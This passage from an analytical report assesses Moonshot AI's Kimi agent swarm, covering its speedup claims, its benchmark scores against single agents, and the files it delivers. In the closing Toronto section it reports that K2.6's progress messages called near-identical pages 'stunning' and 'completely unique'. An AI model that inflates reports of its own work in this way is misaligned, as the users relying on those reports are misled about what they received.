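Some of the 4.5-fold speedup at the highest target, 70 percent, may also reflect the swarm's higher accuracy more than the time it saves by working in parallel. On WideSearch overall, a single K2.5 agent scored 72.7 percent and the swarm scored 79.0 percent. The target is therefore close to the single agent's limit, and the last few points before a limit tend to be slow.

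It is also unclear whether Moonshot timed the runs or counted their steps. The technical report presents the range of 3 to 4.5 as a reduction in execution time. The launch post for *Kimi K2.5* gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps, "translating to" as much as a 4.5-fold reduction in actual time. Moonshot may have measured both and found that they agreed, or it may have assumed that every step takes equally long. The launch post separately mentions an 80 percent cut in running time in internal tests. This is probably the same result rounded up, since a 4.5-fold speedup cuts running time by 78 percent.

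### Why 100 agents aren't 100 times as fast

Some of a swarm's work has to happen in sequence. The orchestrator can't assign the subtasks before it has worked out what they are, and it can't finish the table before the reports arrive. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, shows how much this matters. If a share *s* of the work is sequential and *N* workers divide the rest equally, the speedup is:

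Speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

A speedup of 4.5 with 100 workers implies that about 21 percent of the work is sequential. With 300 workers, the speedup would rise only to about 4.6, and no number of workers could bring it above 4.7.

This calculation is only an illustration, because Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many sub-agents the WideSearch runs used. If there were ten, the sequential share would be about 14 percent, and 300 sub-agents could finish the task about seven times as fast. Amdahl's law also assumes that the parallel work divides evenly. When it doesn't, time spent waiting for a slow sub-agent counts as sequential work.

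The number of subtasks sets another limit. *Orchestra-o1* (2026), a system that coordinates agents working with several kinds of media, has a formal model in which parallel subtasks are independent and the only overhead is the time needed to synchronise them. A round then takes as long as its slowest subtask plus the synchronisation time. Five subtasks can therefore give at most a fivefold speedup, and only if all five take equally long and synchronisation takes no time. This limit holds for a table with five natural parts even if the swarm can run 300 sub-agents.

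Larger swarms make more sense for larger tasks. If a task tripled in size but took no longer to plan and merge, the same arithmetic gives 300 workers a speedup of about 11.6 times over a single agent, compared with 4.5 times for 100 workers on the original task. That is probably too optimistic, since 300 reports take longer to merge than 100. If planning and merging also took three times as long, the speedup with 300 workers would be 4.6 times, the same as on the original task.

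In its K2.6 launch post, Moonshot AI claims that the larger swarm reduces waiting time and expands what a swarm can do. The second claim is easier to defend, but the post includes no timing figures for either.

### The same 4.5 for three models

In February 2026, Moonshot AI gave a speedup of 4.5 times for K2.5 with up to 100 sub-agents. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page, repeats that figure for up to 300 sub-agents and attributes the range of 3 to 4.5 times to K2.6. Moonshot AI's current help page still gives 4.5 times, although the swarm now runs on K3.

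The speedup given for K2.6 most likely comes from the K2.5 test on WideSearch. Moonshot has published no separate timing test for K2.6, and it is very unlikely that three different models and two sizes of swarm all produced the same speedup. The YouTube task would have made a good comparison, because Moonshot describes versions with 100 and 300 sub-agents, but it hasn't published a running time for either.

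If the figure holds for K2.6, a survey of a hundred companies that takes a single agent three hours would take about 40 minutes.

The speedup is probably smaller for other kinds of task. On its K2.6-era help page, Moonshot AI reports about 40 percent fewer critical steps on BrowseComp than with a basic form of context management, a speedup of about 1.7 times. That seems plausible because one clue in BrowseComp often leads to the next. However, the accuracy scores listed with this result are far below any that Moonshot has published for K2.5 or K2.6 on the test, so the result may come from an earlier experiment.

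### An independent test with K3

*MS-Eval* also measures speed in critical steps. Its 166 workplace tasks include managing courses, analysing company data and preparing presentations. Its harness builds on Kimi Code, Moonshot's open-source coding tool. For tasks in which a model delegated and succeeded, *MS-Eval* compares the number of critical steps with the number a single agent needed. A score of 50 percent means the two numbers were the same, and a 4.5-fold speedup would score about 82 percent.

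K3 scored 50.3 percent, which means it saved about 1 percent of the critical steps. GLM-5.3-Flash, the best of the eight models, scored 54.0 percent and saved about 15 percent.

Poor delegation explains only part of this. In one version of the test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash received an ideal plan for each task, which specified when to use sub-agents and what each should do. The plans were meant to allow as much parallel work as possible, but the model still scored only 53.5 percent, which corresponds to about 13 percent fewer critical steps. The plan for one task, a presentation about research papers, has nine sub-agents in three groups that run one after another, which leaves much of the work in sequence.

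The study also looked at 625 cases in which the setup with sub-agents did better than the single agent, either because it succeeded where the single agent had failed or because it used fewer steps or less money. In 305 of them, the main agent hadn't delegated anything. Parallel work explained the better result in 129.

These results suggest that people who use sub-agents for ordinary office work should expect much less than a 4.5-fold speedup. They don't contradict the WideSearch result, because the tasks here are less wide and K3 is a different model.

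### What critical steps leave out

The critical-steps formula counts every step as equally long. In the two K2.6 programming runs described earlier, tool calls averaged 11 seconds in one and 47 in the other. A sub-agent that makes 30 searches of two seconds each would finish in a minute, while one that opens 10 pages at 20 seconds each would take more than three minutes. If the two ran in parallel, the formula would count the first sub-agent's 30 steps, even though the second determines how long the work takes.

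*EdgeAgent* (2026) describes a system for running several agents on a user's own computer. In a test with three agents, one stalled for 53 seconds while waiting for an outside process. Letting the other agents use the hardware during such waits cut the total time from 286 to 238 seconds, or by 17 percent. Counting steps would not reveal the stall or the time saved.

Writing the final answer may not count as a step, since it involves no tool call, but it still takes time. At an assumed but reasonable speed of 50 tokens per second, the orchestrator needs four minutes to write a 12,000-token table (300 rows of 40 tokens each).

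The formula also assumes that all the sub-agents in a stage can start at once. If the servers can run only 100 of 300 at a time, the rest have to queue. A stage of ten steps then takes about as long as 30 steps, but the formula still counts ten. According to *MS-Eval*, Kimi Code runs up to 128 sub-agents at a time by default, so it would need at least three rounds to run 300.

Search engines and websites may also limit requests. If all 4,000 steps of a full swarm were searches and the search service accepted ten per second, the searches would take almost seven minutes instead of the two and a half estimated earlier.

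Critical steps don't measure total computation either, so a swarm can save time by using many more tokens. The DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* notes that Moonshot didn't disclose how much processing and memory K2.5's sub-agents needed for their speedup.

*EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents with small language models, gives no general figure for the speedup from parallel work and advises developers to measure it on their own systems and tasks. That would be sensible for K2.6 too, particularly for people who run the model on their own hardware. Bhabra reports tokens and costs for Doubleword's security audit with K2.6, but not how much time the swarm saved.

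### Waiting for the slowest sub-agent

One slow sub-agent can cancel much of the benefit of parallel work. *EffGen* recommends running agents in parallel when their subtasks take similar amounts of time, and warns that the advantage often disappears when a few take much longer than the rest. For example, if one subtask takes 100 steps and nine others take five steps each, a single agent needs 145 steps to do them all. A swarm of ten needs 101 critical steps, so it is only 1.4 times as fast.

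Larger swarms are more likely to include a slow sub-agent. Suppose each sub-agent normally finishes in 10 steps but has a 1 percent chance of getting stuck and using all 100 steps it is allowed. With 100 sub-agents, the chance that at least one gets stuck is 63 percent. With 300, it is 95 percent. The average length of the stage rises from about 67 steps to about 96.

The orchestrator can reduce this risk by dividing the work evenly, which PARL's limit on critical steps encourages. But K2.5's orchestrator can't predict every slow website or stop a sub-agent that gets stuck.

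One remedy is a time limit. The orchestrator in *ArcticSwarm* waits until all its agents finish or 300 seconds pass, a default the user can change. Agents that finish early review other agents' work. With this limit, an orchestrator whose slowest sub-agent needs ten minutes could continue after five, but one row of the table would be missing.

The orchestrator can also work while its sub-agents run. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes instructions for a main agent that delegates programming work. The agent should keep the job that blocks its next step and delegate jobs whose results it doesn't need yet. It should then continue with other work and wait only when it needs a result immediately. If the main agent has 20 steps of its own and a sub-agent needs 30, overlapping them takes about as long as 30 steps instead of 50.

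A swarm can lose time when it waits for every job in one stage to finish before starting the next. Suppose it has to research two companies and then check the results. Company A needs 10 steps of research and 30 of checking, and company B needs 30 and 10. K2.5's orchestrator would start both research jobs, wait for the slower one, and then start both checks. Each stage would take 31 critical steps, including one for the orchestrator, for a total of 62. If each check could start as soon as that company's research was done, both companies would be finished after about 42 steps, including two for the orchestrator.

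If an orchestrator can react only after a sub-agent has finished, corrections are delayed. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* points out that the orchestrator also loses the sub-agent's work in progress, so a replacement has to rebuild it.

The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a riskier approach called speculative execution. The agent predicts its next step and starts on it before the earlier result arrives, much as a computer processor does with instructions. An orchestrator with 95 of 100 reports could start its analysis and revise it if necessary when the last five arrive. But a wrong prediction wastes computation, and the orchestrator would have to notice the mistake.

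Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, go further and let several copies of a model read one another's work while they are still writing. The copies share the model's internal record of the text it has processed, so they don't have to exchange finished messages. In one example, one copy reasons about a problem while another summarises each paragraph for the user as soon as it is finished. A swarm that worked this way could start merging a sub-agent's report before it was finished, or detect early that two sub-agents were doing the same research.

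The method needs no extra training, but it needs direct access to the model's memory, which is possible with open weights but not through an ordinary online service. Yakushev and colleagues tested it with Qwen models on live video, video games and computer monitoring, not on research swarms. The models could also set up and change their own parallel processes, though not yet reliably. This is close to what an orchestrator does.

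## Whether the swarm gives better answers

Moonshot AI launched the swarm in January 2026 and, in a post the next month, promised better results as well as faster ones. Its evidence comes from three tests, two public and one private. The K2.5 swarm beat a single K2.5 agent on all three, but the size of the lead depends heavily on what the single agent could do when its context window filled up.

### What the tests ask

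BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers, according to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a page that collects scores on the test. The answers are easy to check but very hard to find. A made-up example is "Which novelist trained as a vet, published a single book before 1960 and attended a village school that is now a museum?" InfoQ (2025) reports that people wrote the questions, chose indisputable answers that wouldn't change over time, and tested the difficulty on leading models of the day, including GPT-4o with browsing. The score is the percentage of questions a system gets right.

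*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a different skill with 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, that each ask for a table of facts from the web. One task asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue. No single fact in the correct table is hard to find, but it has 533 rows and 2,665 cells. The researchers dropped any task that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages.

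Moonshot reports the item F1 score on this test. With precision P (correct entries as a share of those given) and recall R (correct entries as a share of those required), the formula is:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Another task is to find the minimum grades that 16 universities require for a master's in civil engineering. With one row per university and four columns, the table has 64 cells. If an agent fills in 60 and gets 54 right, its precision is 90 percent, its recall is about 84 percent, and its F1 score is about 87 percent.

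Moonshot itself wrote the third test, Swarm Bench. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* lists four kinds of task: open-ended web research, downloading large collections of files, reading more than 100 documents, and writing texts of more than 100,000 words. Moonshot hasn't published the tasks, the number of tasks or the scoring rules.

### The scores

The table shows every score Moonshot has published that is relevant to comparing one agent with a swarm, apart from two odd figures on its help page. Moonshot gives no unit for Swarm Bench, but all the other scores are percentages.

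| Test and model | One agent, no context management | One agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| BrowseComp, K2.6 | – | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| WideSearch, K2.5 | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| WideSearch, K2.6 | – | 80.8 | – |
| Swarm Bench, K2.5 | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

On BrowseComp, K2.5's swarm scored 78.4, which is 3.5 points more than the 74.9 scored by a single K2.5 agent using discard-all, a method that lets an agent start again when its context window is full. The Kimi Team reports a gain of 17.8 points by comparing the swarm with a single agent that had no context management and scored 60.6. Others have repeated that number, including Doubleword in the guide to its imitation of the swarm. Discard-all alone achieved about 80 percent of that gain without any sub-agents.

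The larger number is useful to someone whose only choices are a swarm and an agent with no context management. It measures everything the swarm contributes, because sharding is itself a way of managing context. But few people face that choice, since deleting old text takes a few lines of code and helps other developers' models just as much. In Moonshot's own table, context management raised Claude Opus 4.5's BrowseComp score from 37.0 to 57.8, a gain of 20.8 points, which is more than the K2.5 swarm's advertised lead.

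For K2.6, Moonshot AI published only the harder comparison, between the swarm and a single agent using discard-all context management. The swarm scored 86.3, which was 3.1 points higher than the single agent's 83.2. The swarm's maximum size had tripled since January, but its lead over a single agent with context management had not grown.

Points become harder to gain as scores approach 100, so it also helps to compare the number of mistakes. The K2.5 swarm made about 14 percent fewer mistakes than the managed agent, and the K2.6 swarm made about 18 percent fewer. By that measure, the newer swarm helped slightly more, but the difference is too small to mean much.

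### Whether three points could be luck

If a system answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is roughly:

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For the K2.6 swarm, with *p* at 0.863 and *n* at 1,266, the standard error is about one percentage point. The single agent's is slightly larger. Treating the two as independent samples gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference and a 95 percent range of 0.3 to 5.9 points for the swarm's lead. The same calculation for K2.5 gives a range of 0.2 to 6.8 points. Taken alone, each result only just excludes a lead of zero.

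The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the swarm and the single agent answered the same questions and most likely found the same ones hard. If one K2.6 system was right and the other wrong on 10 percent of the questions, for example, the range would narrow to about 1.4 to 4.8 points. A proper calculation would require Moonshot to publish its results for each question. The swarm's lead was also almost the same with two models, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. The swarm probably answers more BrowseComp questions correctly than a managed agent, by something like 40 in 1,266.

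This calculation leaves out some of the noise. Search results change from day to day, but the Kimi Team ran BrowseComp only once for K2.5, and Moonshot doesn't say how many times it ran the test for K2.6. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) criticises the original test for relying on live search services that researchers can't inspect or hold constant, which makes fair comparisons difficult. It therefore replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents. Moonshot's tables for K2.5 and K2.6 don't include BrowseComp-Plus results.

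Testing on the live web could also inflate the swarm's score, because answers to public tests sometimes leak onto websites and a swarm that opens more pages is more likely to find them. Moonshot blocked Hugging Face to prevent this when it ran K2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it mentions no such block for BrowseComp in its notes.

The system prompts also differed. The single K2.5 agent's prompt described the problem as very difficult and included an instruction to recall the question before answering, while the orchestrator's prompt emphasized planning and speed. These differences in wording could have widened or narrowed the measured difference.

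### Tables and large jobs

On WideSearch, the K2.5 swarm led by 6.3 points in the Kimi Team's average of four runs. But the benchmark has few tasks, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how much scores vary between tasks. If the standard deviation were 25 points, which is a guess, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, or less if both systems tended to score low on the same tasks. The lead would then be unlikely to be due to chance.

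The baseline is weak again, though. According to the launch post for *Kimi K2.5*, the single agent had no context management on WideSearch and failed any task that overflowed its context window, which a 533-row task could easily do. Moonshot has never published a WideSearch score for K2.5 with context management, so it is unclear how much of the 6.3-point gain would remain in a comparison like the one that reduced the earlier gain from 17.8 points to 3.5.

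Moonshot did use context management when it tested K2.6 on WideSearch. A single K2.6 agent that dropped old tool results scored 80.8, higher than the K2.5 swarm's 79.0. A single K2.6 agent also outscored the K2.5 swarm on BrowseComp, by 83.2 to 78.4, so three months of work on the model raised both scores more than a hundred sub-agents had.

The K2.6 launch table lists a single-agent WideSearch score of 80.8 next to K2.5's old 72.7, but some of that apparent 8.1-point gain may come from the change in context management. The table has no WideSearch score for the K2.6 swarm, which is surprising because WideSearch is the public test that suits a swarm best. Moonshot may not have run it, or may have found the result unimpressive. If the larger swarm cut the single agent's shortfall from 100 by the same proportion as in January, it would score about 85.

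Item F1 also overstates how useful any system is, because a user who asks for a complete table usually wants all of it to be right. Wong and colleagues found that the best system they tested in 2025, a team of agents, got 5.1 percent of the tables entirely correct, and most systems got close to none. With enough retries, item scores approached 80 percent, about the level that K2.5's swarm and K2.6 later reached. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each cell right 98 percent of the time has a 27 percent chance of producing a perfect 64-cell table. For an even chance of a perfect Taylor Swift table, it would need to get each cell right 99.97 percent of the time.

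People working alone also struggled, succeeding on about 20 percent of the tasks, but several people who checked one another's work could get nearly all of them right, given enough time. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend agents that search in parallel and also cross-check. Kimi's swarm searches in parallel, but Moonshot doesn't report how many complete tables it gets right, which would show how well it cross-checks.

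The swarm beat a single agent by 16.7 points on Swarm Bench, Moonshot's private test, a larger gain than on WideSearch. The Kimi Team says it designed the Swarm Bench tasks to reward parallel work, and two of the four kinds resemble tasks it used to train the orchestrator. The single agent also appears to have had no context management, since the report's default for agent tests is to have none. Without it, an agent can't read more than 100 long documents, so it would fail many tasks however good its research was. Claude Opus 4.5, working alone, scored 45.8 on the same test, ahead of a single K2.5 agent. The swarm's gain is decent evidence that it can finish very large jobs, but much weaker evidence that its answers are better on jobs that one agent can also finish.

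### Two misleading numbers

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 82.7 percent on BrowseComp, according to Moonshot AI. Some guides to K2.6 mistakenly list its score as 78.4 percent, which is the K2.5 swarm's score.

The mistake probably comes from copying the launch table as plain text. Its swarm row has only two scores, K2.6's in the first column and K2.5's in the last, with empty cells for the three American models in between. Without the empty cells, K2.5's 78.4 moves into the second column, which belongs to GPT-5.4. The K2.6 swarm then appears to lead GPT-5.4 by 7.9 points instead of 3.6. The 3.6-point lead is that of a swarm over a model working alone. When K2.6 also runs as a single agent, its lead over GPT-5.4 is half a point.

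Moonshot AI states on its help page that the swarm raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 15.9 percent with a single agent to 33.3 percent. Neither figure matches anything in the K2.5 report or the K2.6 launch post. At 33.3 percent, the swarm would be only a little more than half as accurate as a single K2.5 agent without context management.

Alongside these figures, Moonshot claims that the swarm needs about 40 percent fewer critical steps than basic context management and is faster and more accurate than "dropping everything". This resembles a chart in the technical report that compares the K2.5 swarm with discard-all on BrowseComp. The figures could be two points from an early part of that chart, where both systems had taken few steps, or they could come from a less trained version of the model. Moonshot hasn't explained them. It used the same pair on the help page for the K2.6 swarm and has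 kept them on a page that now describes a swarm running on K3, so they shouldn't be taken as a result for either model.

### Coordination or more computation

A team of agents can do better than one agent simply because it does more work. If that explains the swarm's lead, a user might get the same improvement by letting a single agent work longer or by running it several times.

Moonshot's tests can't show which of these explanations is right. On BrowseComp, the K2.5 orchestrator had 15 steps and each sub-agent had up to 100, so a group of 20 sub-agents could take 2,000. The Kimi Team hasn't published the single agent's step limit or how many tokens either system used. It reports that the swarm was more accurate than discard-all at equal numbers of critical steps. But critical steps measure elapsed work, not the total across all sub-agents, so the swarm may have done twenty times as much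 work overall.

Moonshot AI warns that a swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task. If the same was true of the BrowseComp runs, the right comparison for the swarm would be several runs of a single agent.

Running a single agent several times could plausibly close most of its gap with the swarm. As an invented example, suppose a single K2.6 agent always gets 70 percent of the questions right, never gets another 10 percent right, and gets the remaining 20 percent right two times out of three. It would average 83.3 percent, almost exactly its real score. If it answered each question five times, which can be done in parallel, and the majority decided, it would get about 79 percent of the uncertain questions right and score 85.8 percent overall. That is a gain of 2.5 points, compared with 3.1 for the swarm, so coordination would contribute almost nothing in this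 example.

The split could just as well be less favourable to voting. If the agent fails the same questions every time because it always starts from the same wrong clue, five runs are no better than one. An orchestrator can detect that a line of search has failed and assign sub-agents to other clues. In the novelist example, one sub-agent could go through lists of writers who trained as vets while another looks for schools that became museums. Moonshot hasn't published whether K2.6's errors are mostly random or mostly repeated from run to run, though this would be simple to measure.

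Xu and colleagues tested their four-billion-parameter model on WideSearch, both alone and in a team. They ran every system four times and reported the average item score and the average of the best score on each task.

| Item F1 on WideSearch | Average of four runs | Best of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 20.1% | 30.2% |
| Team, untrained | 31.2% | 42.3% |
| One agent, trained | 28.1% | 39.2% |
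| Team, trained | 40.0% | 51.8% |

In both cases, the best of four solo runs scores within about a point of an average run by the team. A team with up to 10 sub-agents at a time may well use as much computation as four solo runs, although the part of the study that reports these scores doesn't compare how much each used. The comparison favors the single agent because it assumes a perfect way of choosing among the four tables, and a user without an answer key can't tell which is best.

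The same study also has evidence in favor of using teams. When the researchers added more sequential work instead of more sub-agents, the score soon stopped rising. Sequential work was therefore a poor substitute for more sub-agents, at least with a model this small.

A bigger model worked well as a substitute for a team. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 41.3 percent as a single agent, slightly above the trained team's 40.0 percent. It also got more whole rows right, with a row score of 20.7 percent against 15.3. Using several agents did not guarantee a high score. Two other multi-agent systems, built on models with eight billion parameters, scored 20.2 and 23.7 percent, below the trained single agent, which has four billion.

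### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's 2025 account of its own research system is the best-known evidence from another developer. A lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 directed sub-agents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On an internal test of research tasks, this team scored 90.2 percent higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone. The figure is a relative improvement, so if the single agent had scored 40, the team would have scored about 76. Anthropic didn't publish the actual scores.

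One example task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team of agents divided up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This is the same kind of task as a WideSearch table or Moonshot's 100 YouTube niches.

Anthropic attributed the gain largely to token use. In its analysis of BrowseComp results, the number of tokens an agent used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance by itself, and the number of tool calls and the choice of model explained most of the rest. Anthropic also reported that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while its multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent.

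On this account, a team works largely because it can use more tokens on one problem than a single context window allows. The gain is still useful, but a 90 percent improvement over an agent with a quarter of the token budget is weak evidence for the value of coordination. Anthropic advised against teams for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, which it said includes most programming tasks.

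### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

In the study of error amplification mentioned earlier, Kim and colleagues removed this advantage by giving a team of agents the same total budget as a single agent.

The results varied widely with the task. On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator did about 81 percent better than single agents. One agent can study a company's revenue while another looks at its costs and a third at the market, and their findings are easy to combine. On planning tasks set in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Each item the player crafts uses up materials and changes what the player can do next, so dividing the work mostly adds messages about a situation that has already changed.

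Results on BrowseComp-Plus fell between these extremes. Orchestrated teams did about as well as single agents, and teams whose agents could talk to one another directly did about 9 percent better. These results are the most relevant to Moonshot's BrowseComp scores, and they suggest that an orchestrator with the same budget as a single agent might do little or no better on such questions.

The study also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer mistakes to correct, but coordinating a team takes just as much work. K2.5 alone was above that threshold on BrowseComp even without context management, and K2.6 was far above it. The swarm's three-point lead, achieved with a larger budget, is consistent with this pattern.

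The threshold may not hold exactly for Kimi's swarm, however. None of the models in the study was a Kimi model, and the experimenters assigned the team structures instead of letting a trained orchestrator decide whether to delegate. A well-trained orchestrator would work alone on the Minecraft tasks and avoid most of the loss. WideSearch also resembles the financial tasks more than it resembles BrowseComp, so the swarm could do much better in an equal-budget test on WideSearch.

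### Rivals and outside tests

In January 2026, the Kimi Team presented the K2.5 swarm's 78.4 on BrowseComp as a new record, about six questions ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro at 77.9. In April, the K2.6 swarm's 86.3 was again the highest score in Moonshot's table. It led Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 85.9, by about five questions, which is well within random variation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 82.7. Moonshot's tables contain no swarm scores for its rivals, so they can't show whether Kimi's way of organising agents is better than anyone else's.

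Those standings are now months old, and K3 has replaced K2.6 in the swarm. Newer scores need careful reading, because Steel.dev warns that its leaderboard mixes different kinds of systems, including models with and without browsing. BrowseComp is also becoming less able to distinguish between systems, because the K2.6 swarm missed only about 173 questions in April, and a few of those may have faulty or outdated answers.

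No outside group appears to have published a comparison of the K2.6 swarm with a single K2.6 agent. The closest independent studies, SwarmBench and MS-Eval, tested other Kimi models in other harnesses. In many MS-Eval cases, the setup with sub-agents did better without delegating anything, only because one attempt had gone better than another. This is a good reason to be cautious about any small lead.

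Doubleword ran K2.6 as a swarm in its own harness to audit 2.4 million tokens of code. It reports that the audit used 5.6 million tokens in total, about 2.3 times what it would take to read every file once. Each file went to one sub-agent. Doubleword doesn't report how many flaws a single K2.6 agent would have found with the same number of tokens. The model's weights are open, so anyone with the hardware could run that comparison.

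## The documents, websites, slides and spreadsheets it delivers

A program can score BrowseComp questions and WideSearch tables because they have correct answers, but a market report doesn't. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for coding and office work, notes that reports and presentations have no simple pass-or-fail test because they have to make sense, be consistent, rest on evidence and be useful in practice. The model's developers used an AI agent to judge the finished files.

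Moonshot has published no such scores for the files that K2.6's swarm produces. The evidence for their quality is example runs that Moonshot selected and a few tests by outsiders.

### From one request to finished files

Moonshot AI advertises "end-to-end outputs" from "a single autonomous run". The user makes one request, and the swarm searches, analyses, writes and returns files that open in Word, Excel, PowerPoint or a browser. In one demonstration on the company's product page, more than 50 agents produce a market research report. In another, the swarm delivers a market strategy as a PDF, a slide deck and an Excel workbook.

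According to Moonshot AI's help page from the K2.6 period, users can watch the run live, including the websites the swarm visits and each agent's progress, and they also get a folder with all the intermediate files. These files could help someone trace a doubtful figure in the final report, though few people will read the records of 100 sub-agents.

The run ends with a first version. To change it, K2.6 users had to switch to single-agent mode. On the newer swarm with K3, Kimi chooses between chat and agent mode automatically.

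### Skills

With K2.6, Moonshot also introduced Skills, a way to make new files resemble old ones. Moonshot's help page *What Are Skills* describes a Skill as a folder with a fixed structure that contains the procedure for a type of task, conventions to follow, reference templates and sometimes scripts. Skills don't change the model's parameters. The agent works out which ones are relevant to a request and loads only the parts it needs, which saves space in its context window.

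Moonshot AI's *Use Skills in Agent Mode* explains how users can create a Skill from finished work. They upload up to three Word, Excel, PDF or PowerPoint files or screenshots, each no larger than 100 MB, and describe what the Skill should do. Kimi then generates the Skill, which they can edit. For later tasks, they can select the Skill from a menu or let Kimi decide when to use it. Kimi decides based on the Skill's description, so a vague description may cause it to overlook the Skill or apply it to the wrong job.

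Suppose a consultancy uploads its best presentation. The Skill might record that every slide title states a conclusion, every chart has a source line and the last slide lists the next steps. Kimi can then follow the same rules in a presentation about a different market. But it has to infer which features of the original were rules. If the original had twelve slides because the client owned twelve shops, the next presentation doesn't need twelve. The Skill also can't supply the research behind the original. It can make Kimi put a source under every chart, but someone still has to check that each source supports its chart.

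A shared Skill should be especially useful in a swarm, because 20 sub-agents writing 20 chapters could all follow one template. Moonshot claims that using Skills in the swarm produces more consistent work, but it hasn't published a comparison with and without a Skill or explained how the Skill reaches the sub-agents. K2.5's `assign_task` tool passes on only the assignment text, so either the orchestrator copies the rules into every assignment or the harness gives each sub-agent access to the folder. Some Skills have a "swarm" suffix and work only in the swarm, which suggests that Moonshot has adapted at least those for it.

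### Moonshot's four examples

The K2.6 launch post describes four runs in one sentence each. It doesn't mention how many attempts each run took or whether anyone edited the files afterwards.

The number of attempts matters because K2.6 can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. On Claw Eval, a test of agents that Moonshot ran without the swarm, K2.6 succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 80.9 percent of the tasks, but in all three on only 62.3 percent. It had both successes and failures on nearly a fifth of the tasks, so someone could show either result for those.

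K2.6 "designed and executed" five quantitative trading strategies across 100 global semiconductor assets. A quantitative strategy is a fixed rule for buying and selling, such as buying the ten shares that rose most in the past six months. "Executed" presumably means that K2.6 tested the rules on past prices, not that it traded with real money. It delivered spreadsheets and an executive presentation, and turned a slide style modelled on the consultancy McKinsey into a Skill.

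An outsider could use the spreadsheets to compare the prices with stock exchange records, recalculate the returns and check that no rule used information from the future. It would be harder to find out how many rules K2.6 had tried and dropped. If a worthless rule has a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one of five will. With 20 versions of each, or 100 rules in all, the chance is over 99 percent. The choice of companies can also make the results look better than they should, since a list of today's leading chipmakers leaves out the ones that failed. Moonshot gives no returns, test period or trading costs for the five strategies.

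Spreadsheets can also have faults that a screenshot doesn't reveal. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of how well agents build financial workbooks, examined K3 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. K3 kept inputs, calculations and results apart and wrote accurate notes on rounding. But it typed fixed numbers into summary sheets where formulas belonged, and often gave no source for its growth assumptions. If a user lowers the growth rate from 5 to 3 percent, the calculations change but the summary stays the same. Neither K2.6 nor the swarm produced these workbooks, but users can check the swarm's financial models for the same faults in a few minutes.

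K2.6's score on a test of professional work is another reason to check the files it delivers. It scored 27.9 percent on APEX-Agents, which includes investment banking tasks, compared with 11.5 percent for K2.5 and 33.3 percent for GPT-5.4.

K2.6 turned an existing astrophysics paper into a Skill, including its "reasoning flow" and how it visualised data. It then produced a 40-page, 7,000-word paper, 14 charts and a dataset of more than 20,000 entries.

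That is only 175 words per page. At 500 words per page, the text would fill 14 pages, leaving 26 for charts, tables and references. The dataset also probably took less searching than its size suggests. Even if K2.6 had used all 4,000 steps of a full swarm, it would have needed to find five entries per step. More likely, it downloaded an existing catalogue or generated the entries with code. Both are normal in astronomy, but generated entries may be simulations rather than observations.

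An astronomer with the files could trace the entries to their source and redraw the charts. Comparing the new paper with the old one would also help, because a model that copies another paper's reasoning may reach a similar conclusion whether or not the new data support it. The launch post doesn't mention what the new paper found, whether the finding was new or whether an astronomer read it.

The 100 sub-agents used one uploaded CV to produce a list of 100 jobs in California and a customised résumé for each.

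Anyone can check whether the jobs exist, are still open and appear only once, but only the applicant can properly check the résumés. An agent that adapts a résumé to an advertisement may change "some experience with Python" to "expert in Python". If one statement in 100 is wrong and each résumé contains 30 statements, about 26 of the 100 résumés will have at least one error. Moonshot hasn't published an error rate or reported whether the applicant sent any of the résumés or got an interview.

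**Thirty landing pages.** K2.6 used Google Maps to find 30 Los Angeles shops that had no official website, and made a landing page for each: a single web page meant to get visitors to do something, such as call the shop. The launch post calls these pages "high-converting", meaning that a large share of visitors do so, but it doesn't include the visitor figures needed to support that claim.

The shops' details are easier to check. An outsider could search for each shop by name to see whether it already has a website, since a missing link on Google Maps doesn't prove that it has none. They could also compare the address and opening hours on the new page with the real ones.

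### The same job in Toronto

The test with 20 Toronto notaries was very similar to Moonshot's Los Angeles example. Stork.AI, a website about AI tools, describes what appears to be the same test in *Kimi K2.6: The AI That Builds a Business in 40 Mins*. K2.6 judged for itself which notaries had outdated websites and estimated the size of the market.

All 20 landing pages looked the same. The testers then asked for a different style on each one. After another 17 minutes, the pages had their own colours, animations and header images, but their sections still followed nearly the same order. K2.6's progress messages described all 20 images as "stunning" and the planned pages as "completely unique", so these messages were a poor guide to the result.

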